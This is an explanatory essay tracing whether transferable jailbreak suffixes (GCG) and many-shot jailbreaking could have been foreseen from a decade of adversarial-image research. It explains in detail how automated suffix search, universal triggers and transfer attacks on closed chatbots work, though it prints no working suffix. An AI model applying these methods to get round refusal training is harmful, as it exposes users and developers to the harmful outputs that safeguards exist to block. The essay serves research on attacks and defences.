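# Transferable jailbreak suffixes and the precedent of adversarial images

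## What the two jailbreaks are and what counts as predicting them

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues described a computer search for short strings of text that can make a chatbot answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The team ran the search on small open models, but the strings also worked, with very uneven success, on commercial chatbots whose internals the team could not see, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Researchers had known for ten years that image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, have a similar weakness, in that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools another. Could anyone have predicted the text attack from that record? The same question applies to the technique in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which requires a very long input but no search.

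### How a chatbot answers, and how it learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and the answer grows token by token. If $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ stands for the probability of the next token after the first $n$, then the probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

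$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The user's message is only part of the model's input. The chat application adds the developer's instructions before it and a marker after it, where the assistant's turn begins. Someone attacking a public chatbot normally controls only the message. The message's length is limited by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. According to Anthropic, the context window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and a million or more for some models by April 2024.

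Developers build such a model in stages, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Pre-training on a vast body of internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. The resulting model is capable, but Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that faithfully reproduces the patterns of internet text also reproduces its toxicity, and often does not follow instructions. The developer therefore trains it further on sample requests paired with good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that stage, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model until it writes answers that the second one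 scores highly. When a request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. Here, an aligned model means a language model with this further training, meant to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

All of this training works by shifting probabilities. It makes a model very likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal, but a helpful opening remains possible, though very unlikely. A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users had been writing jailbreaks by hand well before July 2023, for instance by posing as researchers who needed samples of what a chatbot should not say. Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both found that the first few tokens of the answer matter most, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

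Many-shot jailbreaking depends on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input with no change to its weights, the internal numbers learned in training. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, will probably supply the French.

### What an automatic attack needs

A program that searches for a jailbreak needs a number to tell it whether one candidate is better than another. That number is the loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. Zou and colleagues chose as their target an opening phrase in which the assistant agrees to the request and repeats it, and defined the loss as the negative logarithm of that phrase's probability:

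$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

$x^{\star}$ stands for the target tokens. Suppose there are three, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The product of these probabilities is 0.04, and the loss is about 3.2. If a change to the input raises each probability to 0.9, the product rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.3. The attacker looks for the input that minimizes the loss.

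The search is quick because it uses the gradient, the direction in which changing the input alters the loss fastest, and a single calculation gives this for every part of the input. In an image, the attacker can follow the gradient directly because pixel brightness can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder because tokens are discrete, and no token is one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method of the July 2023 paper, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then computes the true loss for a random sample from the list, keeps the best swap and repeats the process.

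Calculating a gradient in this way requires the model's weights. An attack made with access to the model's internals is called a white-box attack, and one made without that access is called a black-box attack. Only black-box attacks are possible on most commercial chatbots.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a hardly perceptible alteration, found by maximising the network's error. The term is now used more broadly, and here it means any input deliberately optimised to make a model err. A jailbreak written by hand is therefore not an adversarial example, however well it works, and neither is a many-shot prompt in its basic form. This is one reason to expect research on adversarial images to be less informative about many-shot jailbreaking than about the suffixes.

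Zou and colleagues observe that a jailbreak suffix, unlike a change to an image, doesn't have to be small. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog too much, it becomes a picture of something else, and the classifier is no longer wrong to label it differently. But no text added to a harmful request should make the harmful answer acceptable, so the attacker can add any text that works, even gibberish.

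An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another. It is universal if a single perturbation (a fixed alteration) or string works on many different inputs. An attack can have either property without the other. Transfer gives an outsider a way to attack a closed model, by building a white-box attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

Researchers report how well an attack works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests on which it succeeds under a stated judging rule. The rule matters as much as the percentage. Zou and colleagues required the model to reproduce a given harmful string exactly in one test, and accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request in another. For Google's PaLM-2, they drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any one complied. The standard defence from image research is adversarial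 training, which means training a model on attacks against it, paired with the correct response. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences for classifiers that have remained effective, though it requires a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automatic search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes using hundreds of these examples.

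### Four claims in place of one

"Jailbreaks will happen" is too vague to test. Anyone who said so once chatbots were in public use was right, and would have been right whether or not the July 2023 attack had ever worked. That result combines four claims, and a person could have expected some of them and not the others:

1. Existence: some text makes an aligned model comply.
2. Automation: a program can find such text.
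3. Universality: one string works for many requests.
4. Transfer: the string works on models the attacker cannot inspect.

By mid-2023, handwritten jailbreaks had made it common knowledge that working inputs existed, but this did not mean that a program could find them. Carlini and colleagues set up test cases in which they knew a working input existed, and the leading search methods of the time still failed to find it. Without universality, an automated attack would have been a smaller discovery, because the attacker would have to run a new search for every request. The attack would also have threatened mainly open models if it had not transferred, and anyone with the weights of an open model can also remove its refusals by further training. Transfer made the attack work on commercial chatbots, and it is the claim to which the image precedent is most directly relevant.

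The list fits many-shot jailbreaking less well. Automation is barely relevant, because the attack requires no search. Someone predicting this attack would have had to foresee that a very large number of examples succeeds where a handful fails, so that the longer context window itself makes the attack possible. Universality (whether the same method works for many kinds of request) and transfer (whether it works on more than one company's models) apply with little change.

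### What counts as evidence

A dated public statement of one of these specific claims can show that someone predicted it, and published results from which the claim followed can show that someone could have predicted it.

A statement from June 2023, a month before the suffix paper, is an example of the first kind. Carlini and colleagues had found that they could easily make models that accept pictures misbehave by altering the picture, and they conjectured that better text attacks may give an attacker just as much control over models that only read text. This counts because it is public, dated and specific about automation. It counts for less than it could have because they did not mention one string working for many requests, or success on models the attacker cannot directly access, and they said only that improved attacks "may" achieve this control. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr also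 worked on both the June statement and the July paper, so it is hard to treat the forecast and its confirmation as fully independent.

Evidence of the second kind is harder to judge because it can be unclear whether a prediction "followed" from earlier work. Szegedy and colleagues showed that altered pictures fool networks trained on different data. Applying that result to chatbots requires assuming that language models share weaknesses the way image classifiers do. A fair assessment has to state this assumption and consider what published evidence supported it at the time. It also has to consider precedents other than images. Zou and colleagues note that attacks on audio models had often transferred less well, so a forecaster in 2022 who started from speech recognition might reasonably have predicted that the suffixes would not transfer.

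People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how likely it looked beforehand. This hindsight bias is a particular danger here because anyone who rereads ten years of papers on adversarial images already knows which findings later mattered.

Researchers have written so much about attacks on neural networks that a search for correct forecasts alone would find one for almost any outcome. A fair count therefore also includes failed forecasts, experiments that pointed the other way, and omissions. If a developer published a long account of how people might misuse its model and left out automatic search, that is some evidence that the developer did not expect it. An omission is weaker evidence than a wrong forecast, since the developer may have known of the weakness and kept quiet about it.

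Remarks made after a discovery can show that people were surprised by it, but not that anyone predicted it. Zou and colleagues introduce their finding on transfer with the word "surprisingly". In its post on many-shot jailbreaking, Anthropic concluded that harmless-looking improvements such as longer inputs can have "unforeseen consequences", but acknowledged that researchers had already studied versions of the attack with short inputs. Both remarks come from people presenting their own findings, and neither shows what a well-informed reader could have worked out earlier.

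Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing them, and Anthropic briefed other developers before its own post of April 2024. If one of these companies issued a warning in the weeks just before publication, it may only have been repeating what it had learned in private, so that warning is weaker evidence of prediction than the same warning from a year earlier.

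## 2013 to 2019: altered images that fool many classifiers

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues asked how little a picture has to change before a neural network mislabels it. They treated a picture as a list of $m$ pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and a classifier as a function $f$ that gives the list a label. Starting from a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest alteration $r$ that makes the classifier output $l$:

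$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so the team minimised a sum of two terms instead:

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

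The first term penalises large alterations, and the second falls as the network gets closer to outputting $l$. The constant $c$ balances the two, and the team searched for a value of $c$ whose solution produced the wrong label.

The method worked on every picture tested, on every network. Some were small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Another was AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The largest had about a billion learned parameters and was trained on YouTube images. An average pixel change of 0.0065, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make AlexNet misclassify a picture.

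### Transfer was partial from the start

The team had expected the exact alteration to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they tried the images altered to fool one MNIST model on five others. A name such as 100-100-10 gives a network's layer sizes, here two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. Images altered to fool the 200-200-10 network fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3% of the time. The rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Random noise with an average size of 0.1 per pixel fooled neither network, although it was larger than the deliberate alterations, which averaged 0.065 and 0.058. The two networks mislabeled about 5% of the images only when the noise reached 0.3.

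Across all pairs of the six models, the rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights, but the rate in the other direction was 11.7%.

All six models were trained on the same images, which might have explained their shared errors. So the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, then altered images from a separate test set. The table gives the share of images each network mislabelled.

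| Images altered to fool | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise, size 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 100-100-10, first half, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123-456-10, first half, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
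| 100-100-10, second half, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise, size 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The networks mislabelled about 2% of unaltered test images, so 5.9% is a real but small effect. In the lower half of the table, enlarging the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised transfer to the network with entirely different training data from 5.9% to 43%, while noise of the same size still had almost no effect. How well an attack transfers therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the input, which matters for jailbreak suffixes because they don't have to be small.

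These figures all come from small networks that sort digits into ten classes. Szegedy and colleagues had only informal experimental evidence that larger image networks would behave the same way.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were very rare but close to every ordinary picture, like the rational numbers among the reals. That guess did not explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason for two networks to err on the same rare images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause, that the networks behave too much like linear models.

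A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that it has 1,000 inputs and that the average size of a weight is 0.1. An attacker moves every input by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, and the score rises by 1.0. In general, for $n$ inputs with mean weight size $\bar{w}$, each moved by $\epsilon$, the shift is

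$$\Delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, n\, \bar{w}$$

No input moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a picture has many. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, moving each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.03.

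Suppose a second classifier for the same task has weights of the same size, and their signs agree with the first classifier's on 75% of the inputs. The attacker's alteration raises its score by 0.75 through the 750 inputs where the signs agree and lowers it by 0.25 through the other 250. The net shift is 0.5, half the shift in the first classifier. Whether the attack transfers to a given picture depends on how close that picture was to a different label. If the attacker doubles the movement to 0.02, the shift returns to 1.0, which matches what happened when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their alterations. The signs of two unrelated classifiers would agree on about half the inputs, so the shift would be about zero.

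Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this reasoning to apply, because designers choose components that are easy to train. If so, an attacker needs only one gradient calculation. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss $J$ for the correct label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

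This crude method made one MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of images. In the best-known example, a network that had recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that altered images transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this by comparing the wrong labels that different models chose. When a deep network and a simple linear-style classifier both mislabelled an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model both mislabelled an image, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis did not account for every shared error.

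They also concluded that if the direction of an alteration matters more than the picture it starts from, one alteration should work on many pictures, which turned out to be a good forecast.

### Attacking a model from outside

The early experiments assumed that the attacker had the weights of some model, or enough labelled data to train one for the same task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed that assumption. Its attacker can only send inputs to the target and read the labels it returns. The attacker has the target label a few images, then uses them to train a substitute, a local model that imitates the target. Next the attacker changes each image slightly in a direction to which the substitute's output is sensitive, has the target label the new images, and trains the substitute again. After a few rounds, the attacker uses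 the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples and sends them to the target.

The team tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. When they built their substitute starting from 150 MNIST images, the MetaMind classifier mislabeled 84.24% of their altered digits. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it mislabeled 78.72%. This second substitute read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a substitute does not have to be accurate to produce effective attacks. With simpler substitutes, the same approach caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

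These attacks were less similar to the 2023 attack on commercial chatbots than they seem. The researchers had uploaded the MNIST training data to MetaMind themselves, and the service trained the target on it. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), customers also trained the Google service on their own data, whereas Google had trained its separate vision service itself. The attackers didn't need to know the target's design, but the task was simple and they knew exactly what it was. They also allowed large changes, up to 0.3 per pixel, which visibly altered the digits but left them readable.

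Transfer also depended on the kind of model under attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several kinds of classifier on MNIST and tested every pairing. Between neural networks with separate training sets of 10,000 images each, at least 49% of adversarial examples transferred. But when the examples came from a different kind of model, neural networks were the most resistant targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, had error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%. These rates varied so much that knowing adversarial examples transfer gave little idea what rate to expect for a new pair of models.

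### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An attacker may want any error, or one particular error. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, showed how much this difference matters. They took five large networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph they built untargeted examples, meant to produce any wrong label, and targeted ones, meant to produce a specific label chosen in advance.

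Untargeted examples transferred well, with each network mislabelling between 61% and 95% of the images built on another network. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network they were built on, but did so at most 4% of the time on any other, and larger alterations did not help.

What did help was to build the example on several networks at once. If $p_i(l \mid x')$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the chosen label for an altered image $x'$, the team minimised

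$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(l \mid x')$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. This is the same kind of loss as the one in the suffix search. The reasoning was that an image that fools four networks probably depends less on the quirks of any one of them. The team attacked four networks together and tested the result on the fifth. The chosen label now appeared on 38% to 46% of images when the fifth network belonged to the ResNet family, which also supplied two of the four. For the two networks with no close relative among the other four, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the rates were 24% and 11%. Untargeted examples built in this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

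Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its model and had not supplied its training data. Of the targeted images built on a single network, 57% received labels unrelated to their real content, but only 2% received a label close to the one the team had chosen. For images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged these matches by eye, and the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, this is the closest parallel in the image record to the attack of July 2023, because the team built its attack entirely on open models and it sometimes worked on a commercial system they could not inspect.

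The image literature did not settle which of these figures should apply to chatbots. A jailbreak aims at a particular outcome, which suggests the low figures for chosen labels. But *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that the distinction between causing a chosen error and causing any error disappears when a classifier has only two labels, because only one error is possible. The high figures are therefore the better guide if an aligned model in effect decides between complying and refusing, while the low figures are better if the attack has to produce one specific answer out of countless possible ones.

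### One alteration for most images

In all of the experiments so far, the attacker computed a fresh alteration for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single alteration $v$ that works on most pictures. They required $v$ to be smaller than a fixed limit $\xi$, and to change the label that a classifier $\hat{k}$ gives to a picture $x$, drawn at random from natural images, with high probability:

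$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current $v$ already fools the network on a picture, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would fool the network, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it has grown past the limit. It repeats this until $v$ fools the network on enough of the pictures.

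The alterations were computed from 10,000 pictures and changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on the network. An alteration computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, still fooled one network on over 30% of new pictures. Random alterations had to be much larger to fool a network as often. At a size where the universal alteration fooled a network 85% of the time, a random one fooled it 10% of the time.

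The team also tested each alteration on five networks other than the one they had computed it for. It changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels, and they called such alterations "doubly universal" because they worked across both pictures and networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had given a reason to expect this two years earlier, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the existence of universal perturbations surprising. The suffix attack similarly works across both prompts and models. The result is a weaker precedent for attacks that aim for a chosen outcome, since the team did not pick the new labels. Most altered pictures received one of a few "dominant" labels that emerged from the search.

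### Why should two models share a weakness?

Results from larger networks soon conflicted with the linear explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to each other for most images. In the worked example above, that corresponds to two sets of weights whose signs agree only about half the time, so the attack should have failed to transfer, but it still transferred. The networks did have aligned decision boundaries, which are the surfaces in the space of all possible pictures where a network's label changes from one class to another.

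In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which an image could be altered to fool a network, with each direction at right angles to all the others. For a simple MNIST network, they found about 44 such directions per image on average, and about 25 of those also fooled a second network. Adversarial examples thus fill a broad region around each image, and the regions of two models overlap. The overlap was much smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, where the counts were about 15 and 2.

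They also measured the distance between two models' boundaries. For most pairs, this distance was smaller than the distance from an image to the first boundary. An attacker who pushes an image a little further than needed to cross one boundary will therefore usually cross the other as well.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that two accurate but fragile models don't always share adversarial examples. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Then they changed two pixels in the centre of every image, so that the two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The quadratic model could use this signal, because the sign of the pixels' product distinguishes the digits, but no linear model can. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither one's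 adversarial examples fooled the other. Transfer therefore depends on whether two models have learned to use the same features, which accuracy on the same task doesn't guarantee.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps. In one experiment, the team altered training images slightly so that a network gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network labelled unaltered pictures correctly far more often than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

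*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* points out that this would explain why transfer occurs between networks of different designs. The weakness comes from the data, and models that learn from similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since models that use the same features should also have similar boundaries. But neither account gives a transfer rate for a new pair of models. According to *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, the fundamental reasons for transfer were still not well understood in 2021.

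### Defences that failed

Averaging several models was an obvious defence, since their individual quirks might cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, but adversarial examples built on just one of them still caused an error rate of 87.9%. Training on adversarial examples worked better. It cut one MNIST network's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still highly confident in the mistakes it made. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this kind of training helped much less against universal alterations. It reduced the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2% when they computed a new alteration for the retrained network, and the rate was 80.0% after a second round of training.

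Some defences looked stronger than they were. Many of them relied on gradient masking, which spoiled the gradient an attacker would follow but left the decision boundary roughly where it was. An attacker can get round this by using the gradient of an undefended substitute and transferring the resulting image. Tramèr and colleagues found that simple adversarial training moved the boundary too little to stop such attacks. In their measurements, the attack moved an image by 5 units, but the image had to move only 1.64 units to cross the undefended model's boundary and another 0.63 to cross the adversarially trained model's.

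In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them with attacks designed for each detector. They and Anish Athalye then examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of the nine relied on some form of gradient masking, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The designers had generally tested their defences against existing attacks, but an attacker who knew about a defence could design a new attack against it.

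### What a careful reader could have concluded by 2019

By 2019, researchers had good reason to expect that any standard neural classifier would have adversarial examples, and that an attacker with its weights could find them by following the gradient. They could also expect some of those examples to fool other models for the same task, and more to do so if the attacker built them on several models or made larger changes. Research had also established that a single alteration could work on most inputs. It was sensible to assume that a new defence would fail once a skilled attacker studied it, though adversarial training was a partial exception.

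*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists transfer between different machine learning techniques, and between models for different tasks, such as outlining objects and detecting them. Tramèr and colleagues had also tested transfer outside images, using a collection of Android apps in which each feature is either present or absent. They changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average, using one alteration rule that did not depend on the model, and cut a linear malware detector's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. This result is relevant to text, which also consists of discrete units, although switching a feature on or off is much simpler than writing a sentence.

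Zou and colleagues noted that attacks transferred less well between speech recognisers than between image classifiers. Speech recognition was arguably a closer precedent for chatbots than image labelling, because a speech recogniser also outputs a sequence of words and an attacker usually wants a particular sequence. This gave some reason to doubt that attacks would transfer well between chatbots.

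The image results therefore supported the prediction that if someone found an automatic search that worked on one language model, some of the attacks it produced would probably work on others trained on similar data, and that building the attack on several models would improve the odds. The results did not show how likely anyone was to find such a search, because every strong attack on images relied on small, continuous changes to pixels, and researchers did not yet know whether a search through words could do the same. They also could not be used to estimate how often an attack would transfer to a commercial chatbot. Even among image classifiers, published transfer rates ranged from almost no images to nearly all of them, depending on the models and the attacker's goal.

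## 2017 to June 2023: attempts to build the same attack in text

The strongest attacks on images changed pixels by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. Between 2017 and early 2023, researchers found several ways around this, which let them fool text classifiers and steer language models that had not been trained to refuse requests. But when Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best methods on an aligned chatbot in June 2023, both usually failed.

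### Why a gradient step misses the words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Each embedding is a point in a space, but only some tens of thousands of points in that space correspond to real tokens. A step along the gradient therefore almost always ends at a point that no text can produce.

Rounding to the nearest token doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with "cat" at 1.0 and "dog" at 2.0. A small step from 1.0 to 1.3 rounds back to "cat" and changes nothing. A larger step to 1.6 rounds to "dog", but the gradient at 1.0 only describes the loss near 1.0 and may be a poor guide to the loss at 2.0. Trying every string is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens.

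The other difficulty was deciding what counts as a fair attack. Unlike a small change to a picture, any change to a sentence is visible, and a single word can change the correct answer. If an attacker turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie", a classifier should switch from positive to negative. Researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore usually required the altered text to keep its meaning.

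*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding text instead of changing it. A program inserted a distracting sentence into the paragraph without changing the correct answer or misleading human readers. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36% on F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. When the program could insert ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four systems fell to 7%. The two averages cover different sets of systems, but they suggest that an attack works much better when the added text doesn't have to be readable. The suffixes of July 2023 weren't readable either.

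### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without taking a step between symbols. They attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The classifier represents each character as a list with one entry for every letter in the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient contains the rate at which the loss $J$ changes with each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap at position $i$ is

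$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the rate is 0.9 for the new letter and 0.2 for the old one, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap. Measuring every swap exactly would mean running the classifier 13,800 times for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. To combine several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step and extends them all.

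They tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news stories into four categories, and let it alter up to 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of stories. In one example, changing a single letter in the word "mood" made the classifier move a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Training the classifier on examples generated by HotFlip cut the success rate to 69.32%. Adversarial training had also given only partial protection against image attacks.

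Swapping whole words was far less effective. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech, and they left very common words alone. Under these rules, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Much of text's apparent safety compared with images came from these rules, which someone attacking a chatbot has no reason to follow.

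### One string for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve the original wording and looked for a short string that would work on any input. They described these "triggers" as a version for text of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found for images. If $t$ is an ordinary input drawn from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants and $f$ is the model, they looked for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that minimises the average loss:

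$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\big]$$

The search starts from a repeated filler word such as "the". It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and uses a HotFlip-style estimate to rank every vocabulary token as a replacement at each position. A beam search then measures the loss for the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best. Wallace and colleagues also tried stepping through the embedding space and rounding to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

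Adding three words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The team also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built one-word triggers using only two of these models, then tested them on a third. When the second sentence followed from the first, the third model's accuracy fell from 90.88% to about 1% or less. Contradictory sentence pairs were much harder to attack, and the model's accuracy on them fell by only about 19 percentage points on average.

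Wallace and colleagues traced this success to the training data, where the trigger words were already strongly associated with a particular label. All three models had learned this shortcut from the same data. This fits the explanation Ilyas and colleagues gave for images the same year, that attacks transfer because models learn the same fragile patterns.

Question-answering systems were a harder test, because the attack counted as successful only if the system gave one exact answer chosen in advance. Triggers built on one system succeeded on 31.6% to 48.3% of questions for that system, depending on the type of question, and on 4.2% to 49.7% for three other systems. Building the trigger on two systems usually improved transfer, as it had with images. On one outside system, the success rate rose from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions but fell from 31.4% to 24.8% for "when" questions. The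 trigger contained the chosen answer, so the system only had to select it, which is easier than writing it.

The closest of these experiments to a jailbreak used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made such statements likely. When they prompted GPT-2 with the resulting six-token string, 63 of 100 outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. One word in the string referred to a racial group, but that word alone produced such statements only 2% of the time. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the trigger did not have to overcome a refusal.

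Wallace and colleagues also explained why this could matter for security. Anyone could use a universal trigger once it was published. Since universal attacks often transfer, an attacker could also build one on their own model, trained on similar data, without access to the target. Wallace and colleagues described this plan four years before the July 2023 paper. Their account counts as a prediction of universality and transfer for language systems in general, but they could hardly have had aligned chatbots in mind, and they did not discuss whether training a model to refuse would stop the attack.

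### Better searches, not all of them for attacks

Some of the next advances came from people who wanted useful prompts. *AutoPrompt* (2020) describes a search for prompts that reveal what the language models BERT and RoBERTa have learned, for instance about facts or sentiment. The search uses the gradient to rank tokens, then computes the exact score of the best candidates. GCG uses the same basic procedure. Research on writing prompts therefore also improved the tools for attacking models, and a forecaster who followed only security research could have missed some of the progress.

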